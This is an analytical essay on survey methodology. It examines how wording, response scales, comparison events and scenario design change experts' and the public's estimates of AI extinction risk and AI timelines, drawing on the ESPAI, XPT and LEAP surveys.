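A larger total can be more accurate. People who saw the car diagram without its ignition branch put too little probability on "all other causes", and the full diagram corrected that oversight. Experts asked about "AI catastrophe" could make a similar mistake. A researcher who has spent years on loss of control may give little thought to power grids or to interactions between many AI agents, and may put more probability on catastrophe after seeing them listed. The superforecasters described earlier, who were unusually accurate,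 also broke questions into smaller ones.

A single question also influences estimates. By Fox and Clemen's account, a yes-or-no question pulls people toward 50%, which is further from a small probability than the value that any of the lists with one catastrophic option pulls them toward. In ESPAI, the shorter question produced the higher average. Anyone who rejects the Delphi figures because of their format has similar reason to doubt the direct question on extinction.

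The case for the longer list is strongest when its categories don't overlap and include dangers the experts had overlooked. The Delphi list's categories do overlap, and probably only some of them cover overlooked dangers. Most of its experts would have known about AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons without a reminder. But the study also brought in specialists on subjects such as privacy and unemployment, whose knowledge a survey about "AI catastrophe" might have missed.

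An interviewer could learn more by showing experts their inconsistent answers. The expert who gave the hospital event 2% as a whole and 3.5% when its parts were added up would have to change one of the figures. If the expert says, "I hadn't thought of criminals hijacking the agent", 3.5% is probably the better estimate. If the expert had thought of every cause before answering 2%, the extra 1.5 percentage points probably came from the way the researcher asked.

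## How wording shifts the estimates of AI researchers

The 2023 round of ESPAI surveyed thousands of AI researchers and put different wordings of the same question to different random groups, so that their answers could be compared. It varied the wording of questions about the probability of human extinction and the date when machines will outperform people. No other published survey gives such direct evidence of how much a description changes AI researchers' estimates.

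In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied (15%). The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. The researchers assigned wordings at random, so a difference between groups that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

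AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a later round, from 2024, with results "coming soon", but the 2023 figures appear to be the latest published. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (March 2026) still used them as its benchmark.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They worded the cause differently for two groups, and asked a third for the probability that the outcome would occur before a deadline. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version of their paper.

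| Cause named in the question | People | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because naming a particular cause can't make an event more probable. The general question also covers extinction while people remain in full control of AI, for example if a government uses it to design a weapon and releases the weapon on purpose.

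*Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) had found the same pattern among professional forecasters. One group judged how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and gave higher probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy: people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. A break in relations seems more plausible when an invasion explains it. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise make extinction seem more plausible to researchers who can't picture how "AI advances" would kill everyone, because it suggests how that could happen.

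In both studies, different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is in the group's estimates, and no individual was shown to contradict themselves.

Misreading could also explain the ESPAI result. A hurried reader could take the inability to control AI as given and answer how likely extinction would be in that case. Suppose every researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do. Those who read the question as intended will answer 10%, and those who take the loss of control as given will answer 50%. If only one person in twelve makes this mistake, the group's mean rises by 3.3 points, about the size of the gap in the table. The survey can't distinguish this misreading from a true conjunction fallacy, but a follow-up could by asking for the two probabilities one after the other.

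The deadline in the third row also narrows the event, so it should lower the estimates, and it did. The mean fell by 1.8 points, and the share of people answering 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%. So researchers did not simply give higher numbers to longer questions. It is also reasonable that the drop was small, since most of them expected machines to surpass people well within a century, and a disaster from such machines would probably happen before 2123.

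### How three points can double a median

The control wording raised the mean by 3.2 points. Individual answers varied a great deal, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the mean) of 23 and 26 points in the two groups. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would usually push the gap, is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points

The 3.2-point gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the true effect is probably between about 1 and 5.5 points. Dividing the gap by the typical spread of 24 points gives a standardised difference of 0.13, which is small. Someone shown the estimates of two researchers, one picked at random from each group, could guess who had seen which question only slightly better than chance.

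Yet the median doubled, from 5% to 10%. People answering such questions favour round numbers, and hardly anyone chooses 7%, so the median stays at 5% until just over half of the group answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. The share answering 10% or more was 47% for the general wording and 51.4% for the control wording. If ten of the 661 people given the control wording had answered 5% instead of 10%, their median would have dropped below 10%.

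A few changed answers can double the median while barely moving the mean. In a hypothetical group of 101 people, 53 answer 5% or less and 48 answer 10% or more, so the median is 5%. If four people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%, but the mean rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. The actual rise in the mean was 3.2 points, so some researchers in the upper half must also have given much higher answers.

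*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a median of 5% for the general wording and 10% for the control wording in the previous year's survey. Grace called this weird and suggested that it might have arisen because the two questions went to different people and the median sat close to the divide between 5% and 10%. That was plausible at the time, because only 149 and 162 people had answered, and the 4.8-point gap between their means had a standard error of 2.7. A much larger sample showed the same gap a year later, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Pooling the two rounds, with more weight on the larger one, gives an effect of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1.

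A newspaper could truthfully report that AI researchers see twice the risk when asked about losing control, but its readers would badly overestimate the effect of the wording. The same gap also appears between regions, with a median of 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took theirs in Europe or North America.

Who answers can matter far more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports responses to an adapted version of the general question from people attending a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean was 50.5%, 34 points above the researchers'. The audience had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of typing a number, the question had an extra phrase about AI developing "unimpeded", and two years had passed. The effects of these differences can't be separated, but together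 they would make a 3-point wording effect hard to detect.

### All tasks or all occupations

The largest effect in ESPAI is on timing, in the questions about tasks and occupations from the first section. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

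The two questions may not describe the same event, but if anything, the answers should be in the opposite order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the occupations should be automated first or at the same time.

Grace and colleagues got the years 2047 and 2116 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at the raw answers and found that their medians are just as far apart, so the statistical procedure isn't responsible for the gap.

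| Median answer | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 20 | 70 |

Researchers who saw the word "task" typically rated full automation within 20 years fifteen times as likely as those who saw "occupation" did.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, and offer several explanations apart from the words themselves. Only the people who answered about tasks had first read an instruction to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The others would have had reason to give later dates if they expected a war or a collapse, but this can't explain much of the gap. A researcher who saw a 30% chance of full automation within 20 years if science continued undisturbed would have to put the chance of a major disruption at 93% or more to arrive at 2% overall.

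The preceding questions may better explain the gap. Before they considered all occupations, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name and date a job that would be among the last to be automated, and most often chose one in computing and mathematics, close to their own work. Someone who has just given a date for such a job can't consistently give an earlier one for all jobs. The people asked about tasks didn't answer these questions first and may never have thought of a hard case. This is the unpacking effect from the previous section in the opposite direction, because the details that came to mind were obstacles.

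Grace and colleagues add two more possible explanations, based on talking to people who tried out the questions. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of an occupation but not when they think of a task. They may also estimate when society will actually automate the jobs, although the question told them to consider only what is feasible. In either case, the word "occupation" would have led them to estimate the timing of a different event. Asking a random group the occupation question without the lead-up would show how much of the gap is due to the word, but Grace and colleagues did not include such a group.

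Readers of the survey mostly never learn that it produced two forecasts, one for tasks and one for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite it and found seven that gave either forecast. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. Writers who choose the question with the earlier date are in effect choosing the wording after the fact. Adamczewski merges the two into one forecast, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, but concedes in a footnote that a purist might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". The purist has a point here, because few researchers in either group would recognise an average of 2% and 30% as their own estimate.

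### Asking for a year or for a probability

Questions about tasks and occupations may describe different events, but ESPAI also varied how it asked about the same event. For every question about timing, half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half received fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probability that the event would happen by then. If a respondent had a settled view, their answers would fit the same probability curve in either format.

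Researchers who were asked for years predicted earlier arrival than those who were asked for probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. In 2022 the figures were 29 and 46 years, and the 2016 survey showed the same pattern.

In Adamczewski's example of the retail salesperson, about half of the people who supplied probabilities thought there was at least a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043, compared with about 85% of those who supplied years. Both groups were random samples of the same researchers and were forecasting the same thing, so this is a framing effect by the definition in the first section. The possible explanations for the gap between tasks and occupations don't apply here. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and give both equal weight.

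The effect may not extend to every subject. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats in May 2024 to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning that it can feel or perceive. They found no significant difference between the formats. This is more surprising because people who supplied years could not answer "never", which should have made their forecasts earlier and produced the same gap that ESPAI found. However, the test pooled both samples, so it doesn't establish that the researchers alone were consistent. Opinions on machine consciousness also vary enormously, which could hide a moderate effect.

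### An extra example that made no difference

Grace and colleagues tried once in ESPAI to broaden a category by adding a new kind of example. They defined "AI safety research" for respondents and gave four examples, including making systems easier for people to interpret and studying long-term risks to human existence. A random half also saw a fifth example, methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. All respondents then rated how much society should prioritise such research compared with how much it does now.

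The fifth example had no detectable effect on support for safety research. The standardised difference was −0.03, well within what chance would produce, and about 70% of all respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The example could have shifted support either way, because in some circles people who work on bias and people who work on extinction regard each other as rivals for attention. About 1,300 people answered, enough to rule out an effect much larger than the 0.13 for the control wording.

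The result fits with the weak effects of labels on the public. But a fifth example adds little for a respondent who already has a definition and four examples. The scale, from "much less" to "much more", is also coarse, so a researcher could come to think of safety research differently and still tick "more".

### Safety researchers and the shadow of nuclear war

Two older surveys described an AI disaster in other terms. Neither assigned its wordings at random, so they illustrate the effect of wording better than they measure it.

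In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Forty-four replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

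Here the same people answered both questions and could see them side by side, so most of the difference is probably deliberate. Several explained that even if researchers find a way to make AI safe, the companies that build it may not use it, which would count under the second question but not the first. Estimates that differ by category can therefore reflect disagreement about causes, which a survey should pick up.

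The comments also show how much an answer can depend on the interpretation of a single phrase. One respondent answered 50% to the second question but said the answer would be about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another gave 56% but said that the literal meaning of the words would lower it to 38%. A third respondent would have gone from 96% to 85%. These shifts of 11 to 35 points, among specialists in the subject, are many times the effect of the control wording on the average ESPAI respondent. The survey's medians don't show them. Many other respondents noted that their numbers were unstable or would change with more thought.

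The second survey, from 2022, covered researchers in computational linguistics, the study of how computers process language. Grace and colleagues report that 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part. They judged whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". About 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

The comparison to nuclear war is meant to convey the size of the harm, but it may also suggest a sudden, military event. A linguist who worries about slow political decay might then disagree with the statement, even though the damage could be as great. The survey can't show whether this happened, because all respondents saw the same comparison. "Plausible" also doesn't correspond to a specific probability. Two people who both put the chance at 5% may differ on whether that is plausible, so the 36% can't be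 compared with ESPAI's medians.

### The critics and the survey's defence

In January 2024, news reports said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from scientists who had received the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

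ESPAI's own results count against parts of this criticism. The three extinction questions do not tell respondents to assume such machines. A separate question about five long-run outcomes does, and its mean was lower. The control wording also comes closer to naming a mechanism than the general wording does, and respondents gave it higher estimates. Adding a mechanism would therefore probably not have made the headlines less alarming, though Van Erven may be right that a question without one is a poor question.

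Dietterich's broader complaint is that a survey that keeps bringing up extinction makes extinction seem more likely. This is harder to answer, though AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents considered everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, which gives some protection against this effect. Comparing this half's extinction estimates with the other half's would test the complaint directly.

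Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, raised a different problem in Scientific American. She said the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences and that busy senior people ignore such invitations, as she had. This is a serious concern, since 85% of those invited did not respond. AI Impacts has a good reply to the more common suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Very few people dropped out partway, and the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the question had been among the least concerned.

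Because respondents favor round numbers, the median can jump sharply, but a median of 5% can also stay the same despite a fair amount of bias, which would shift the mean. These checks don't cover people who never opened the invitation, though many who did answer showed little interest, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts dominated.

Some critics suspect that people who type 5% mean something far smaller. This became more plausible when another study got vastly lower estimates from the public by changing the examples and the scale. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would choose 0 or 1. That reply is persuasive for people who hold such a belief, but less so for people who have no definite belief and type 5% because it sounds like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

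AI Impacts lists as a weakness that its questions combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% belongs to each. Some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. "Extinction" may also bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity mention only extinction, but no one has asked the researchers for the probability of extinction alone.

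AI Impacts considers the survey's conclusion robust because every version of the question has produced a median of 5% or 10%. The results do support the modest conclusion that the field doesn't dismiss the idea of something like extinction, since about half of the researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or more, whatever the wording. The data can't settle finer questions, such as whether the typical researcher's figure is 5% or 10%, or whether researchers fear a loss of control more than other dangers.

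### How the forecasts changed between rounds

Even if every wording of a question produced the same estimate, the forecast could still be wrong, because researchers who share a mistaken picture of AI can give the same wrong answer each time. Grace and colleagues point out that people disagreed so widely on many questions that only a limited number of them can be close to the truth, although averaging many rough guesses has sometimes worked well in other fields.

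For 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, researchers predicted later dates in the later rounds than in the first. But between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

Over the same period, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years closer, a larger change than in the previous six years combined. The two results are consistent because the date for every task depends on the hardest ones, which may not be among the 32. But the general forecast moved thirteen times as far as the specific ones, and excitement after the launch of ChatGPT may be part of the reason.

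The mean extinction estimates hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the control question. An earlier date could raise or lower such an estimate, because faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe but may also bring better tools for doing so. The researchers may have concluded that the danger doesn't depend on the date. Or perhaps many of them answer 5% or 10% to express an attitude toward a remote and unpleasant possibility, and news about AI doesn't change that attitude.

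## How comparison events and response scales set the range

Differences in question wording in ESPAI changed researchers' mean estimates of human extinction by a few percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger change when it asked the same members of the public about the same event twice. The second time, it used a different response scale and added some familiar events for comparison, and the median estimate was hundreds of thousands of times lower.

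### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together superforecasters and experts on various dangers to humanity. To compare them with ordinary people, the institute asked 912 college graduates similar questions. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians were higher than the superforecasters' and lower than the experts'.

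Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the next step in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute went back to the same people and showed them the true odds of ten other events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

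| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270. A government using cost-benefit analysis would respond very differently to the two estimates.

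The ratio between the two risks hardly changed. The median for extinction by AI was two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause in the first set and half of it in the second. These people may have had a fairly steady view of how AI compares with other dangers, but not of how large any of them is.

The second answers are not good evidence of what people had believed all along. If the chance of extinction in the 77 years or so to 2100 were 1 in 15 million, and stayed at that rate, humanity could expect to last for more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts about a million. At the 5% rate, humanity could expect only about 1,500 more years, which seems too short for a species that has survived for some 300,000. But someone who thinks that new technologies have made the world much more dangerous can consistently believe the 5% figure.

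### Separating the scale from the examples

The institute changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, and either could have lowered the estimates.

People mostly see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where numbers below 1% are rare, so a person who wants to say "very unlikely" may choose 1% or 2%. They see "1 in X" in lotteries, where X is often in the millions. The format can also change how large the same probability feels. A risk of 1 in 1,000 may sound serious to someone who would think 0.1% is tiny.

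The examples could work through anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. The two medians, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, are close to the odds for the future president. But examples also give people information. Karger thinks that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a *New York Times* podcast that she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%. Seeing a few known odds might have led Khan to give a number that better matched her optimism.

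The third change was that the respondents had already answered once. When a researcher repeats a question alongside a list of very rare events, people may infer that their first answer was too high.

The institute's follow-up shows that the choice of examples affects the answers. It kept the "1 in X" format but removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger sees two possible reasons. These people may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or they may only be trying to say that the risk is very low, in which case their numbers shouldn't be read as literal estimates. If more than half of a group answered that way, the median would be the probability of the rarest event on the list. That would be 1 in 10 million if the list ended with the president, 1 in 300,000 if it ended with lightning, and 1% if it ended with an event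 that happens to one person in a hundred.

To tell the two causes apart, a researcher could randomly assign new respondents to four groups:

- percentages, with no examples
- percentages, with the examples as percentages (lightning would be 0.0003% and the presidency 0.00001%)
- "1 in X", with no examples
- "1 in X", with the examples as odds

If the response format causes the low estimates, both "1 in X" groups should give tiny probabilities, and the examples should make little difference. If the examples cause them, the second and fourth groups should give similar low estimates. A fifth group could answer in odds after seeing only common events, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6). If that group's estimates were closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million, the format would be an unlikely cause. Each participant would answer only once, so the design would also avoid suggesting that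 a first answer was wrong.

### Which method gives better answers?

A large effect doesn't show which answer is more accurate. Researchers can check accuracy for rare events with known rates, but not for extinction. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed the estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger gave the true figure as about 1 in 50,000.

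In this case the comparison raised the estimate, so examples don't always push people toward smaller numbers. It helped because Rodriguez knew enough about allergies and lightning strikes to work out which was the more likely cause of death. Someone deciding whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than a newborn becoming president has no such knowledge. Examples could therefore make people's estimates about stings more accurate but only anchor their estimates about AI.

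By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment at the institute on small probabilities. The experiment compares ways of asking participants to forecast events whose true rates researchers can look up. Karger said that some ways were producing more accurate forecasts than others, but that only a few hundred people had taken part and the result might not hold up. Karger also acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", a caveat that applies to the tournament's extinction figures.

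*Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, an online discussion of this research aim, contains other suggestions. A survey could first ask only for the order of magnitude, such as whether the chance is measured in tenths, hundredths or thousandths, and then for a more exact figure. This removes the comparisons with lightning and presidents, but respondents would still be choosing from a list of options, and the pull toward equal shares would favour whichever end of the scale the designer had divided more finely. Another suggestion is to show people what their answers imply. Someone who gave 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction by AI would learn that they had assigned two-fifths of the danger to AI, and could then revise either number. That would expose inconsistent answers, but it would not have flagged either of the public's two sets of medians, because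 each was internally consistent.

According to the same discussion, people are more likely to call a one-in-100-million event one in 100,000 than to make the reverse mistake, because they almost never think about events that rare. If that is right, surveys tend to overstate the smallest risks. It doesn't follow that they overstate the risk from AI, which may not be one of the smallest.

### Would experts move as far?

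Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters, though it might. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected both groups to be less affected than the public. Most experts in the tournament already had opinions about these risks that a new format would not easily change, and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

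AI Impacts makes a similar argument in defence of ESPAI, that a researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. But the college graduates could also have answered 0% or 1%, and at least half of them gave 2% or more for extinction by AI before the median fell to 1 in 30 million. The defence therefore depends on AI researchers having firmer beliefs than the graduates did, which this experiment did not test.

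The effect on experts could be large even if it is much smaller than the effect on the public. The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or almost six powers of ten. The table shows what ESPAI's median of 5% would become if researchers' estimates fell by only a fraction of those powers of ten.

| Share of the public's shift | Estimate divided by | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 600,000 | 1 in 12 million |
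| Half | 775 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| A quarter | 28 | about 1 in 560 |
| A tenth | 3.8 | 1.3% |

If experts shifted a tenth as much as the public did, the change would exceed the effect of any wording of ESPAI's extinction question. A specialist who has defended a figure in public for years might shift hardly at all, but the shift is probably larger for the many ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the subject. The experiment would cost little, and we would learn more about the published extinction estimates from it than from another round of the same percentage question.

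### A scale made of historical analogies

In the XPT survey, comparison events came before the answer. LEAP, the institute's repeated survey, has a question in which they are the answer. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver, a writer best known for election forecasts, devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these examples for the upper levels:

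| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | technology of the decade | credit cards |
| 8 | technology of the century | electricity |
| 9 | technology of the millennium | agriculture |
| 10 | technology of the epoch | the rise of humans |

Respondents divide 100% among the levels that AI's impact might reach by 2040. In spring 2026 the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The institute first asked this question in summer 2025. Among people who took part both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%.

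About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, but one point is the distance from credit cards to electricity. Another 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than that, so there were some large changes in both directions even though the average rose only slightly. AI systems had improved a great deal in those nine months, which gave people good reason to revise their forecasts. The institute would have to repeat the question after a week or two, when little had happened, to learn how much of the movement was noise.

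It is less clear what the scale measures. On the earthquake scale that it imitates, each increase of one means that the ground moved ten times as far, which instruments can record, but no instrument can record the impact of credit cards. The levels have an order, but nobody has established that the step from credit cards to electricity is as large as the step from electricity to agriculture, and calculating a mean of 8.06 assumes that they are equal. A mean can also hide what a forecaster expects. A forecaster who is certain of level 8 has the same mean as one who thinks AI is equally likely to resemble credit cards or agriculture.

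The examples affect how readers understand the levels. The 2026 post illustrates "technology of the millennium" with agriculture, whereas *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used the printing press and the Industrial Revolution. A reader who believes that AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution would choose level 9 given the earlier description, but might hesitate between electricity and agriculture given the later one. The institute repeated the same question, so the different examples in its publications probably didn't cause the change in forecasts, but they could change how readers interpret a headline about the "millennium" level.

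The levels also measure the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so a high level doesn't mean a high risk. AI could reach level 10 by ending most disease or by killing everyone, and an expert who compares AI to agriculture could expect either a good or a bad outcome. In the same survey, experts expected a larger impact than the public did, but 57.5% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public.

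### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first survey also described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario falls between these two. Murphy and colleagues at first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

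The LEAP survey question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In November 2025, Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that such a forecast is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote doesn't think the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

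A more detailed critique followed from the forum writer titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. In titotal's example, an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of calling progress rapid if it is, and a 20% chance of calling it rapid if it isn't. The probability that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then

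0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

LEAP asked a different question again, about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". If the expert expects 90% of them to choose it in a world of rapid progress and 20% otherwise, the probability-weighted average is again 36%. That is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises squared error. Under a rule that penalised absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. The same belief can therefore properly lead to an answer of 23%, 36% or 20%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

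The calculation also works in reverse. If LEAP's experts all expected the panel to split in this way and answered exactly as the scoring rule rewards, their average answer of 23% would mean that their average belief in rapid progress was only about 4%, since 20% + 0.70 × 4.3% ≈ 23%. If they ignored the panel and gave their own probabilities, their average belief would be 23%. Some respondents misread the question, including David Mathers, a superforecaster who said he had thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Since nobody knows how many others made the same mistake, the published figure can't be converted into a belief about AI.

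The institute asked about the panel because it can count the panelists' votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. It can then score the forecasts and reward accuracy. Karger added that the format separates an expert's own view from a prediction of what other experts will conclude. As titotal replied, one answer can't separate them, because a forecast of 50% could come from someone who expects the panel to agree but is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random. titotal suggested asking first for the expert's own probability and then for a prediction about the panel.

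By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other supporting evidence. titotal accepted this but pointed out that few of the survey's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that readers were especially likely to quote this one.

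Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It might have anchored respondents to a high level of progress, just as the list of rare events may have anchored the public to a low probability. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

Later evidence on programming favours the institute's view. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate. Success rates are lower on longer tasks, so this is close to the slow scenario's standard of about half of all eight-hour jobs, more than four years early. The household robots better support Bouchard's view, since forecasters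 on the website Metaculus, as Bouchard noted, didn't expect a reliable one until 2032.

But even a realistic scenario can pull answers toward itself. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that only 28% of respondents chose the slow scenario, so most of them can't have found it wildly ambitious. Bouchard replied that if 95% had chosen it, people could have said that respondents had seen through the framing, and that a result can't rule out a wording effect if any other result could be read the same way. Bouchard is right about this. Only giving a random group a second version of the question, with a lower bottom scenario, could show how much the first version shaped the forecasts. The report's author said that LEAP would include such tests and that the institute would publish more about them.

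## When a pandemic or a cyberattack counts as an AI catastrophe

In a hypothetical attack in 2040, a small group of terrorists releases an engineered germ that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a chatbot helped them plan it. Experts' 2026 estimates of the probability of an "AI catastrophe" would depend on whether they counted an attack like this one or filed it under disease or terrorism.

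When an event has several causes, experts have to choose which one to file it under. Two experts who agree about everything that could happen can still give very different probabilities if they choose differently.

### One set of beliefs, three answers

The table shows an imaginary expert's beliefs about events that could kill more than a tenth of humanity this century. To keep the addition simple, the expert assumes that at most one of them will happen.

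| Event | Probability | AI must act on its own | The event must have needed AI | AI must have played some part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control and kills people | 1% | counts | counts | counts |
| Terrorists release a germ they could not have made without AI | 2% | – | counts | counts |
| Commanders use AI to plan a nuclear war they would have fought anyway | 3% | – | – | counts |
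| A natural pandemic, with no role for AI | 2% | – | – | – |
| Total | 8% | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Asked for the risk from AI, this expert could answer 1%, 3% or 6%, depending on the counting rule.

Counting only events that would not have happened without AI comes closest to what people usually mean by a cause, but this test is hard to apply. Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, and it could be even harder to find out whether terrorists would have succeeded without a chatbot. An event can also have several necessary causes. The attack in the table needed AI, the terrorists, and perhaps a supplier who didn't check who was buying. Each of these causes accounts for the full 2%, so the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%.

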